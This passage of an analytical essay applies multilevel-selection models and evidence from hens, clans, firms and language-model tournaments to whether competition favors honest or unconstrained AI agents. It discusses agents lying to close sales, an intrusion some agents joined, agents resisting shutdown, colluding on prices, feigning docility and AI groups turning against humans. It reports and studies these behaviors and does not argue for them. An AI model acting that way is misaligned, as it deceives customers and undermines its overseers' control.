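Here s(x) is a defector's advantage over a cooperator in the same group, G(x) is the group's average payoff, and Ḡ is the average over all groups. The term with s(x) moves every group toward fewer cooperators. The term with λ makes groups with above-average payoffs more common, and the mathematics is the same whether they replace other groups or other groups copy them.

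λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, treats it as the product of two ratios. The first is how often groups replace each other compared with individuals, and the second is how much payoffs matter in those replacements, again compared with individuals. If individuals turn over 50 times as fast as groups, but payoffs matter ten times as much between groups as within them, λ is 10/50, or 0.2. Slow group turnover does not by itself decide which level wins.

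Cooperation survives only if λ exceeds a threshold:

**λ\* = θ × s(1) / [G(1) − G(0)]**

The numerator is what a lone defector gains among cooperators, and the denominator is what a group gains by consisting entirely of cooperators instead of defectors. The factor θ describes how rare it is for a group to start with almost all cooperators. If the groups are spread evenly between 0% and 100% cooperators, θ is 1 and a tenth of them have more than 90% cooperators. In the standard family of distributions, a θ of 2 means one group in 100 is above 90%, and a θ of 4 means one in 10,000 is.

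With the payoffs of the two markets, s(1) is 0.2 and the group gain is 0.8, so constrained agents persist only if λ exceeds θ/4. If θ is 1, they die out at a λ of 0.2, just below the threshold of 0.25. Their long-run share averages 50% at a λ of 0.5, 75% at 1 and 90% at 2.5. In terms of costs and benefits, the condition is b/c > 1 + θ/λ, which has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's condition, with θ/λ in place of n/m.

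Cooney and colleagues also model finite numbers of groups and members. In this version, strong competition between groups makes up for having few groups. For 10 groups of 100 members, the required ratio drops from roughly 13 to roughly 2 if payoffs matter ten times as much between groups as within them.

Which level wins depends heavily on the supply of almost fully constrained groups. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) proves that the threshold depends on the starting distribution near full cooperation, and not on its shape elsewhere. If no group starts close to 100%, θ is infinite and cooperators die out however strong group competition is. This agrees with the two markets, which started at 80% and 20% and where the constrained share would eventually have approached zero. In a group whose members all stay constrained, there are no unconstrained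 agents to outcompete them. In this model, a few such groups therefore matter more in the long run than any number at 80%. The model leaves out migration and retraining, however, and either could introduce unconstrained agents into a fully constrained group.

### When groups do best with a mixture

Adding constrained agents may not always help a group. If every purchasing agent stops to ask its user before an unusual order, business may slow down, and a market in which most agents ask could do better than one in which all do. A model can represent this by letting the benefit of adding cooperators shrink as they become common, for instance with G(x) = 0.8x − 0.6x². A group then does best with 67% cooperators, at a payoff of 0.27, compared with 0.2 for a group made up entirely of cooperators.

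In the model, sufficiently strong competition between groups brings the population to 33% cooperators, rather than the 67% that would maximize a group's payoff. At 33%, a group's payoff is 0.2, the same as at 100%. Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection". Groups at the optimum don't stay there, because defectors keep gaining inside them. Only groups that started with more cooperators can replace them, and those replacements ultimately come from groups near 100%. The population's average payoff therefore can't exceed the payoff of groups near 100%, even when λ is infinite.

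The result does not seem to depend on the details of group competition. In the model in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024), groups compete in pairs and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The same ceiling appeared in Alexiou and Cooney's simulations and in a formula that they conjecture but have not proved.

The strictness of the constraint also matters. In another of Cooney and colleagues' games, cooperators put in a set amount of effort, which one can read as how strict a constraint is. With suitable parameter values, a group does best when every member puts in an effort of 5, which gives an average payoff of 25. But if λ equals θ, cooperators who put in 5 disappear and the average payoff falls to zero, while cooperators who put in only 2.5 survive and the average payoff is 12.5. A stricter constraint benefits the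 group more but also gives each agent more reason to drop it. If competition between developers is weak, a moderate standard of honesty could therefore leave customers better off than a demanding one that no agent keeps for long.

Policing within a group and competition between groups reinforce each other. Suppose cooperators recognize defectors half the time and refuse to help them. In a single group, cooperation then succeeds only if its benefit is more than twice its cost. The same threshold applies when groups compete without policing and θ equals λ. When policing and competition between groups are combined, a benefit of 1.33 times the cost is enough. In a market of agents, a review system that exposes half the liars would therefore help constrained agents more if markets also competed with each other.

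### Mixing

Migration makes groups more alike. When Traulsen and Nowak add it to their model, cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost: b/c > 1 + z + n/m. The added term, z, counts how many migrants a typical group sends out before it disappears. For 100 groups of 10 members, an average of five migrants per group raises the required ratio from 1.1 to 6.1.

The population geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how much difference between groups survives when chance creates it and migration removes it. If each group takes in M newcomers per generation, F settles near 1/(1 + 2M). Two newcomers per generation bring F down to 0.2, the threshold in the two-market example, whatever the group's size. An operator can offer the same agent on a dozen platforms in an afternoon, so differences that arise by chance won't last among AI agents. Copying has the same effect as migration, since operators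 elsewhere will use a prompt once it closes more sales in one market.

In 1990, the cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that mixing between groups weakens group selection much less if the groups have different norms and each norm is stable where it prevails.

In a variant of the two-market example, constrained agents warn each other about unconstrained ones and avoid dealing with them. An unconstrained agent then gets only half the benefit of having constrained agents in its market, so its fitness is 1.1 + 0.5p instead of 1.1 + p. A constrained agent still has a fitness of 0.9 + p, which is higher wherever constrained agents make up more than 40% of the market. In A, where they make up 80%, each constrained agent leaves 1.7 successors and each unconstrained agent leaves 1.5, so the constrained share climbs toward 100%. In B, where they make up 20%, the figures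 are 1.1 and 1.2, and constrained agents gradually disappear. Once nearly all agents in A are constrained, an unconstrained newcomer would have a fitness of about 1.6, compared with 1.9 for the others.

Selection within the markets now makes them more different from each other, so competition between markets has a lasting difference to act on. Cooney proved that, with infinitely many groups, any competition between groups, however weak, spreads cooperation to the whole population in this case. Alexiou and Cooney proved the same for contests between pairs of groups.

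People sustain differences between groups by conforming to the majority and punishing those who break the rules, according to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* attributes the loss of these differences to migration without acculturation, in which newcomers keep their old habits, rather than to migration itself. A platform could acculturate agents by testing them before admitting them or by adding its own rules to their instructions. This works only if local pressure to conform is strong compared with the flow of newcomers. Modelers who assume weak pressure conclude that culture does little for group selection.

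Stability also preserves bad norms. Market B stays unconstrained even though all its agents would do better in A. Operators who drop every agent that refuses an order can keep a market unconstrained, just as warnings about liars can keep one honest.

### Success without death

In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson extended a standard model of imitation to populations divided into groups. In their model, people sometimes compare themselves with members of a neighboring group and copy those who are doing better. A norm that benefits its group can then spread quickly without any group dying out, and useful norms from different groups can combine.

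In the modified two markets, suppose A has only constrained agents and B only unconstrained ones, with fitnesses of 1.9 and 1.1. Each round, some of B's operators notice that A is doing better and switch to constrained agents. If 1% switch each round, the share of constrained agents in B stalls near 7%, because they lose business about as fast as operators adopt them. If 10% switch each round, the share passes the 40% threshold in the sixth round, and from then on constrained agents do better in B too.

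In the blog post *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins asks whether this is group selection at all, since a trait that spreads inside the new group must give individuals some advantage there. Constrained agents have such an advantage only above 40%. Below that, they gain only because operators compare one market with another, so it is reasonable to call the process group selection. Above 40%, they spread through ordinary competition within the market.

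Imitators also need to know what to imitate. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas, which neighboring crews can see and copy, with good bookkeeping, which outsiders can't see. Good bookkeeping can spread only if groups without it fail more often. A developer's published rule against impersonating people is like the antenna, while the training that makes its agents truthful when nobody checks is more like the bookkeeping, unless outside auditors measure and publish the result.

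Members can also move to the more successful group, which *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research* lists as a route alongside survival and copying. Migration helps the better group grow, provided the newcomers adopt its rules. *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating group selection, notes that even the members of a defeated group can disband and join the winners. When a platform closes, its merchants usually move to another, and whether their agents stay unconstrained depends on the rules there.

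### Groups that reproduce as one

Competition between groups has the most influence when members can no longer gain at each other's expense. Biologists call it a *major evolutionary transition* when units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole, as genes did in chromosomes, cells in bodies, and insects in colonies.

The within-group term of the Price equation shows how this can happen. For one group it is −c × p(1 − p), so it is zero if cheating brings no advantage or if the members are all alike. Honeybee workers police each other by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay, which reduces the gains from cheating. An animal's body grows from a single cell, which reduces the differences among its cells. Most of those cells also leave no descendants outside the body, so they can pass on their genes only by helping the egg or sperm cells that share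 them. Chromosomes link genes so that they are copied together, which keeps a fast-copying gene from leaving the others behind. None of these arrangements is perfect. Cooney and colleagues point out that in cancer, cells cheat and cooperation within the body breaks down.

Copies of one AI model already have some of these features. They start with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and a running copy normally cannot reproduce itself. A copy that lies to make a sale therefore leaves no more descendants than an honest one. But if the developer trains the next version on conversations that led to sales, the lying passes to every copy of that version. Copies with identical weights can also behave differently. In the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents joined in while others refused.

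In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considered the extreme case of emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Because software is easy to copy, one emulation could have a huge number of near-identical relatives. Shulman argues that selection would favor *superorganisms*, groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A summary by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attributes the advantages of superorganisms mainly to the ease of duplicating emulations and preserving those with useful traits. An emulation that accepts deletion can leave a saved copy, unlike a worker bee that dies for its colony.

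The argument applies only partly to present AI agents. Emulations would inherit human motives, including loyalty to relatives and fear of death, while a developer can train an agent to accept shutdown without appealing to kinship. Still, accepting shutdown need not be a handicap for constrained agents if selection acts on the whole set of copies. An agent that resists shutdown might keep itself running a little longer, but its developer would be unlikely to build the next version from it.

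The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that people and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells, and says that the outcome depends on governance. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes their paper to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

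One weakness of the comparison is that a language model can serve rival firms and rival countries at once and prosper whichever wins. In complex cells, mitochondria, the descendants of one of those microbes, pass from parent to offspring with the rest of the cell, so they do well only if the cell does. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, which presents Rainey's later work, sets a demanding test, requiring human–AI systems to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization as wholes. A state that runs its administration on its own model, and passes both on together, would come closer to meeting it than a firm that rents a model and can switch suppliers.

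### Cohesion and outsiders

A group whose members never cheat each other can still cheat outsiders. The cells of a wolf, for example, cooperate almost perfectly, and the wolf still kills sheep. Selection between groups favors whatever makes one group grow faster than its rivals, and harming the rivals may do that as well as honest work does.

Harming rivals is more rewarding when there are few of them. Suppose an attack lowers the attacking group's fitness by 0.1 and its rivals' fitness by 0.6 in total. With two rivals, each loses 0.3, so the attacker ends up 0.2 ahead of both, although all three are worse off than before. With 60 rivals, each loses only 0.01, and the attacker ends up 0.09 behind. Having few large groups therefore gives each of them more to gain from attacking the others, in addition to weakening selection for cooperation inside them.

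Selection between developers could favor agents that obey their own developer and accept its shutdown orders, but mislead the public or sabotage a competitor. Shulman wrote that the capacities and internal coordination of superorganisms could increase the risk that they override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. Honesty toward outsiders can spread by selection between groups only if the outsiders can reward it, as customers do when they move to the market they trust.

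| Condition | Level it favors | What to measure for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many small groups | Between groups | Number of independent developers or markets, and of separately chosen versions in each |
| Similar groups compete mainly with each other | Within groups | Share of a developer's customers won from developers with the same constraints |
| Groups replace or copy each other quickly, with large differences in success | Between groups | Turnover and growth of developers relative to turnover and growth of agent versions |
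| Some groups are constrained without exception | Between groups | Share of developers or markets with almost no unconstrained agents |
| Free movement and copying of individual agents | Within groups | Rate at which agents, prompts and fine-tunes enter from other groups |
| Local rules that make unconstrained agents lose business | Between groups, once the norm is stable | Difference in earnings between the two kinds of agent, at various constrained shares |
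| Imitation of successful groups | Between groups, if outsiders can see what to copy | Share of operators who adopt another group's rules, and how well audits reveal them |
| Copies that reproduce only through their developer | Between groups | Share of training data selected by the success of individual agents |

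## How strong selection between groups has proved when measured

The strength of competition between groups is an input to the models. Poultry breeders, anthropologists and economists have each measured something close to it. Their results differ greatly, mainly depending on whether someone was deliberately selecting the groups.

### Hens and quail

Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, so a breeder who keeps the best layers may also be keeping the most aggressive birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes an experiment on White Leghorns, begun in 1982, that selected whole families instead of individual hens. Muir housed the offspring of each father together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family.

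| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed, over the year | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Better survival also explains most of the extra eggs. If the hens had laid faster but kept dying at the old rate, each would have produced about 115 eggs in the sixth generation instead of 237.

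Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens one to a cage, and 9.1% of them died. By the sixth generation, selected hens in crowded cages died no more often than these unselected hens did alone. The comparison lacks unselected hens in crowded cages, which would show whether better care had contributed to the improvement. In a related experiment that partly fills this gap, selecting whole families from the same stock greatly improved survival in shared cages, while selecting individual birds made it worse.

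That result appears in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013), whose own experiment helps to explain why the hens changed so fast. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage, and counted a bird that died as weighing nothing. One line lived in family groups and the other among unrelated birds, with the same feed, crowding and statistical method of choosing parents. Over 17 overlapping generations, the family line gained 1.30 grams per generation and the other 0.13. Mortality was 6.6% in the family line and 8.5% in the other.

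The tenfold difference follows from how much a quail's genes affect other quail. A bird's genes have an effect D on its own weight and an effect I on the weight of each cage mate. Each bird has 15 cage mates, so the full effect of its genes is T = D + 15I. Muir and colleagues estimated a variance of 24.6 for D and 1.04 for I, with a covariance of −1.2 between them, so birds whose genes make them grow faster tend to slow their neighbors' growth.

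If a breeder selects birds for their own growth among unrelated cage mates, the population's gain depends on the covariance of D with T, which is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6. Nearly three quarters of the progress disappears, because every gram a bird gains from its own genes comes with a loss of 0.73 grams from its neighbors' genes.

If the bird instead lives among half-siblings, which share about a quarter of its variable genes, its weight also reflects what genes like its own do to others, since its cage mates carry some of them. This adds 15 × ¼ × (15 × 1.04 − 1.2) = 54 to the covariance, for a total of 60.6, about nine times the earlier figure. The breeder still weighs birds individually, but a heavy bird is now more likely to come from a peaceful family.

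The variance of T (222.6) is larger than the variance of observed weight among unrelated cage mates (about 165). Selection on whole groups can therefore produce more change than the visible differences between individuals suggest. Muir and colleagues say this may be why the hens responded so rapidly at first.

The same reasoning applies to testing AI agents. In the two markets in the earlier example, one more constrained agent among 100 lowers its own fitness by 0.19 and raises the combined fitness of the other 99 by 0.99. A developer who tests single agents in a mixed market would see only the loss. If the developer filled one test market with copies of the constrained version and another with copies of the unconstrained one, the difference in total business would include the whole benefit. Identical copies are the extreme case of a family group, because each copy is affected by what its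 own design does to its neighbors.

When a breeder selects whole groups and keeps only a few families, the stock becomes inbred and loses genes that might have been useful later. Muir and colleagues calculated that a breeder could get nearly the best possible result by giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight, which keeps more families in the program. They add that such conditions may be common in nature. The experiments give little support for that, because people sorted the birds into families, kept them from moving between cages and decided which ones would breed. An experimenter also chose the groups in Michael Wade's 1970s experiments, which changed the size of flour beetle populations by group selection.

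### Clans in New Guinea

Warfare in highland New Guinea could destroy a clan entirely, so selection between groups could occur there without a breeder. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographers' reports from the island to estimate how fast a custom could spread if only the clans that had it survived.

Turchin summarizes their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, whose men had about a one-in-three chance of dying in war, 18% of clans went extinct in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the sample, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically went extinct when it lost a war and its surviving members, who were most of the clan, scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives.

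Even these high rates imply slow change. Suppose a custom completely protects a clan from dying out, and clans without it die out at the median rate. If surviving clans of both kinds replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, each generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. At the highest rate in the sample it would take about 290 years, and at the lowest nearly 7,000.

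Soltis and colleagues reached a similar estimate of 500 to 1,000 years for a single beneficial trait to spread, and regarded this as a minimum. Real customs protect a group only partly, and if a custom only halves the risk of extinction, the 600 years become about 1,150. Refugees who keep their old habits would slow the spread further. Any custom that spread within a few generations must therefore have done so in another way, for instance by people imitating successful neighbors.

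Turchin thinks that even this overstates what warfare did to New Guinea's cultures. Clans belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups, and dialect groups to peoples with a common language. Clans disappeared often, but the island still has more than 1,000 languages, so one people can rarely have replaced another. Most wars were between clans of the same people, so the winner's customs hardly differed from the loser's. He attributes this to mountains and dense forest, and contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian, then Turkic and Mongolic languages spread over thousands of kilometers. Counting languages measures selection only indirectly, since a people can change its laws or religion and keep its language. But the distinction between levels is important, because competition between developers under one state's laws, however fierce, does little to select among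 laws.

The 24 generations in this calculation are rounds of extinction, so their length in years depends on what is dying out. If one in six developers without constraints failed every year, and no developer with constraints did, the constrained share of developers would go from 10% to 90% in 24 years. That is fast compared with New Guinea but much slower than the turnover of agents.

### Firms

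Economists have a lot of evidence on how strongly markets favor better firms. They ask how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from firms improving and how much from better firms taking business from worse ones.

Let pᵢ be the productivity of firm i, sᵢ its share of the industry's workforce, and P the industry average. For firms that exist throughout the period, the change in the average is

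ΔP = Σ sᵢΔpᵢ + Σ (pᵢ − P)Δsᵢ + Σ ΔsᵢΔpᵢ

The first sum measures improvement within firms, holding their sizes at the original values. The second measures the shift of workers toward firms that were already more productive, and the third is positive if the firms that improve also grow. New and closing firms add further terms. The three sums are the Price equation in other notation, with firms as the types and productivity as the trait. The second sum is the selection term divided by mean fitness, and the first and third together are the transmission term, also divided by mean fitness.

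Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. Output per worker rises from 12 to 13 units at one firm and from 8 to 8.5 at the other, while the more productive firm's share of the workforce rises to 55%. The industry average rises from 10 to 10.975. Improvement inside the firms accounts for 0.75 of the increase, the shift of workers for 0.2, and the combination of the two for 0.025. About three quarters of the gain therefore comes from inside the firms, even though one starts out 50% more productive than the other and gains five percentage points of the workforce in a single period.

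Selection between firms is often weak in real industries. In a 2015 study of manufacturers in the United States and Western Europe, Giovanni Dosi and co-authors found that change inside firms contributed more to productivity growth than reallocation between them, and that a firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained little of how fast it grew. More productive manufacturers evidently take over their markets far less regularly than a simple evolutionary model would suggest. Contracts and habits can keep customers with their current suppliers, and some owners prefer higher margins to expansion.

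Retailing is an exception. In 2006, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan reported that new stores replacing much less productive ones accounted for almost all the growth of labor productivity in American retailing in the 1990s. A successful chain can copy a store more easily than a manufacturer can copy a factory. An AI developer can likewise serve new customers by running more copies of an agent, so selection could be stronger among AI developers than among manufacturers. However, it would act on honesty only if honesty affected which developer customers chose.

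One could apply the same formula to honesty, replacing productivity with the share of sales pitches that are truthful and each developer's workforce with its share of usage. In an invented case, two developers have half the market each, and their agents are truthful in 98% and 90% of pitches. If five percentage points of usage move to the more truthful developer, average truthfulness rises by 0.4 points. If usage shares stay the same but the less truthful developer retrains its agents from 90% to 92%, the average rises by one point, so retraining has a larger effect than selection here too.

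Competition can also change how people behave inside a firm without replacing the firm. In a 2018 paper on the origins of human prosociality, the economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele reported that people in more competitive industries were more likely to say that others could be trusted. Trusting people might choose such industries, so the economists also looked at changes over time. Trust rose in American states where competition increased and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory game, people assigned to groups facing stronger competition also became more trusting.

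They favor cultural group selection as the explanation. A firm whose workers shirk and cheat each other is less likely to survive strong competition, so the surviving firms have more cooperative norms, which workers learn on the job. The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't isolate the step in which firms fail. When a worker becomes more trusting after changing jobs, that learning counts as transmission in the Price equation for individual workers. In the laboratory, people may have responded directly to the rivalry, without any group having to fail. People's answers about trust are also an imperfect guide to their trustworthiness, which is the quality that corresponds to an agent's honesty.

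### Teams of language models

Language models may respond to rivalry as well. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that Charles Efferson and colleagues published a year earlier, based partly on experiments in Papua New Guinea. According to the theory, repeated dealings with the same people and competition between groups are together enough to sustain cooperation, but neither is enough alone.

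In each tournament, six agents running the same small model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. In each round, both agents scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action a" and "action b" to keep loaded words out of the prompts. An agent could leave a match after any round, and every five rounds it drew up a plan, criticized it and revised it.

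The tournament had three versions. In the first, every agent played every other agent, and each aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, the agents were in two teams of three, played only against the other team, and aimed for a high team score. In the third, there were again two teams, but agents played teammates as well as opponents and aimed for both a high team score and a high personal one. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three models. The table gives the share of cooperative moves, with the share of cooperative first moves in brackets.

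| Model | No teams | Teams, playing opponents only | Teams, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14b | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third version, as the theory predicts. Cogito was the most cooperative model in every version, but it cooperated most when it played only opponents, rather than in the third version. It also did worse than the others on questions about the rules and the state of play, and Tonini and Galke suggest that it may have been following a general inclination more than a strategy.

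The higher rate for Qwen3 and Phi4 came mostly from matches between teammates, and the scoring is a simpler explanation for that than rivalry. Two teammates earn their team 6 points a round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent pursuing a high team score should therefore cooperate with its teammates whether or not another team exists. Separating the two explanations would have required a version with a team goal and no opposing team. The second version does not isolate competition between groups either, because its matches could also run for many rounds.

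First moves are more interesting, because agents did not yet know whom they were facing. Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated most on these moves in the third version. But two of an agent's five partners in that version were teammates, so a cooperative opening had a fair chance of helping the team. The increase is also less certain than the one for all moves. For both models, the 95% confidence interval for first moves in the third version slightly overlaps the one for the version without teams. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 150 first moves were independent, but those moves came from only five tournaments, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

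A more basic limit is that nothing in these tournaments reproduced. The models' weights stayed fixed, and no winning team had its plans copied into a new one. The experiment measures how agents adjust to a team goal and an opposing team, much as the laboratory game of Francois and colleagues did with people. This may still be useful to developers, since changing the instructions was enough to double Phi4's rate of cooperation. But agents that cooperate because their prompt mentions a team may stop when the prompt changes, and Phi4 cooperated least when it met only members of the other team.

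In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, successful agents left copies, but selection acted on each agent separately. Repeating Muir's experiment with language models would require many teams in which an agent can gain at its teammates' expense, for example by claiming credit for their sales. In one arm, the experimenter would copy all the prompts of the most successful teams. In a second, the experimenter would copy the most successful individual agents from any team, and in a third, choose teams at random to reveal any drift from rewording. If honest reporting spread in the first arm and declined in the second, that would be good evidence that a breeder can favor constrained agents by choosing whole groups.

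It would still be a breeding experiment. The hens became peaceful within a few generations because breeders selected cages by their egg counts, whereas selection among the clans happened only through war and would have taken centuries. The choices of merchants and users who pick AI agents one at a time resemble neither case. To find out what those choices favor, researchers would have to track the use of many agents over several years and independently measure how honest the agents are and how well they keep to their authorized scope. None of the studies of hens, clans, firms or language-model teams did this.

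## Competition between agents inside one market

A merchant who picks AI agents one at a time is selecting within a group, like a breeder who keeps the hen that lays the most eggs in each cage. Since 2023, AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have disagreed about whether such choices will fill markets with unconstrained agents.

### More options, more success

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents with weaker constraints will generally do better than those with stronger ones, because they have more options. Companies adapt agents to their own tasks and give each one a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints, such as "don't lie". Some companies set weaker side-constraints than others, for instance by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent that is able to break the law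 may rarely do so, but it can when breaking the law would help it and nobody would notice.

These agents then spread, because firms use more of whatever works and their rivals copy it. Meanwhile, after months of human checks that find nothing, firms drop the checks to save money. They let agents make larger decisions, and eventually give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back fall behind their rivals. In the last step, AI systems design their own successors, and the generations pass too quickly for people to choose which variants survive.

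Hendrycks calls the resulting agents "selfish", meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. An agent might convince its owner that it is more useful than it is, or gather influence that helps with any task it receives. He also expects agents to succeed by being accurate and efficient.

For constrained agents, the most important step is the claim that an agent with more options does at least as well as one with fewer. This is almost a theorem for a single decision, since the agent with more options can always pick what it would have picked from the shorter list. But the claim can fail when other people react to the list itself. If customers can verify that an agent never lies, some will choose it for that reason, and an agent that just happens to be telling the truth does not get the same benefit. The claim also assumes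 that an unconstrained agent correctly judges when its misconduct will go unnoticed.

### Groups without people

One objection to Hendrycks is that uncooperative groups tend to do badly, so competition between groups should favor AI systems that cooperate with people. He replies that group selection supports cooperation only while the whole group does better than some part of it would alone. If people add nothing to a group of AI systems, a group without people will outcompete the mixed one. Selection between groups would then make AI systems benevolent toward each other and hostile toward humans, much as chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

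People could lose their place in firms even if they added to output. Suppose a firm can hire AI agents at a cost of 1 each or people at a cost of 2 each, and every agent produces 3. With a budget of 100, a firm that hires only agents produces 300. A firm with 60 agents and 20 people gets 180 from its agents, so it falls behind unless each person produces at least 6. If each person produces 5, the firm's total is only 280, even though each person produces more than an agent.

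Hendrycks is equally doubtful about two other sources of cooperation. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer AI systems in return. Kin selection would make AI systems favor each other over people, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. He states Hamilton's rule backward, but the correct rule supports his conclusion.

This reply treats people as staff, but in today's markets they are also customers, owners and lawmakers. A firm without human employees still has to sell to people, or to other firms that do, and it loses business if customers notice that it mistreats them. The reply therefore applies best to a later economy in which AI systems trade mainly with each other.

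A smaller version of the problem can arise sooner if agents in one market cooperate with each other against their customers, for example by agreeing on prices. Li, Acquisti and colleagues checked the emails of their simulated vending-machine businesses for several kinds of misconduct, including collusion.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that it must therefore produce selfish agents. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Animals are *domesticated* while people decide which of them breed and *go feral* when they escape that control. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw.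 GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI development meets a minimal definition, which includes dog breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They still think domesticated AI could be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while controlling every step of their reproduction.

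Lineages also mix more in technology than in most of biology. Developers borrow from their rivals and sometimes redesign a product from scratch, so gradual selection plays a smaller role. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers illustrates this. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

The accusation is fair when it concerns a drive for dominance, but it does much less to undermine the claim about weaker side-constraints, which does not require blind selection. A company that picks the agent with the best results may pick an unconstrained one, knowingly or not. Breeders get the traits they select for and any others that come with them, as poultry breeders discovered when their best egg-laying hens turned out to be aggressive.

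Boudry and Friederich also point to two industries in which competition did not make a dangerous technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich add that such results depend on consumers who want safety, liability laws and strict regulation.

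Aviation and nuclear power became safer in different ways. A plane crash is public, investigators establish the cause, and passengers can avoid the airline. A household cannot tell from its electricity which reactor had the better cooling system, so regulators had to do most of the selecting. A false claim that a pair of headphones is waterproof differs from both cases because few people hear about it and nobody investigates.

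Another objection is that an agent might understand what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so pretense cannot explain how the selfishness arose. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers noticing and selecting against the trait. This is a good answer to the claim that selection alone will create scheming agents. But a sales agent does not need to understand selection or care about its own survival to make a false claim that closes a sale.

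### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in which Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios. Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in July the journal printed a condensed version as a letter, along with a reply. The two scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral, so both sides accept the distinction. They disagree about how near AI development is to the ecosystem scenario and how much protection breeding gives in the meantime.

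Two examples in the paper show how much the scenarios can differ. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human direction, and parasites and arms races appear. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are gradually moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right that people are in control. But tests of programming skill do not measure whether an agent stayed within its authorized scope, so a breeder who relies on them could unknowingly breed agents that exceed it.

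The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains the biologists' main objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Animal breeders selected traits unrelated to their ability to control reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or escape from people. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

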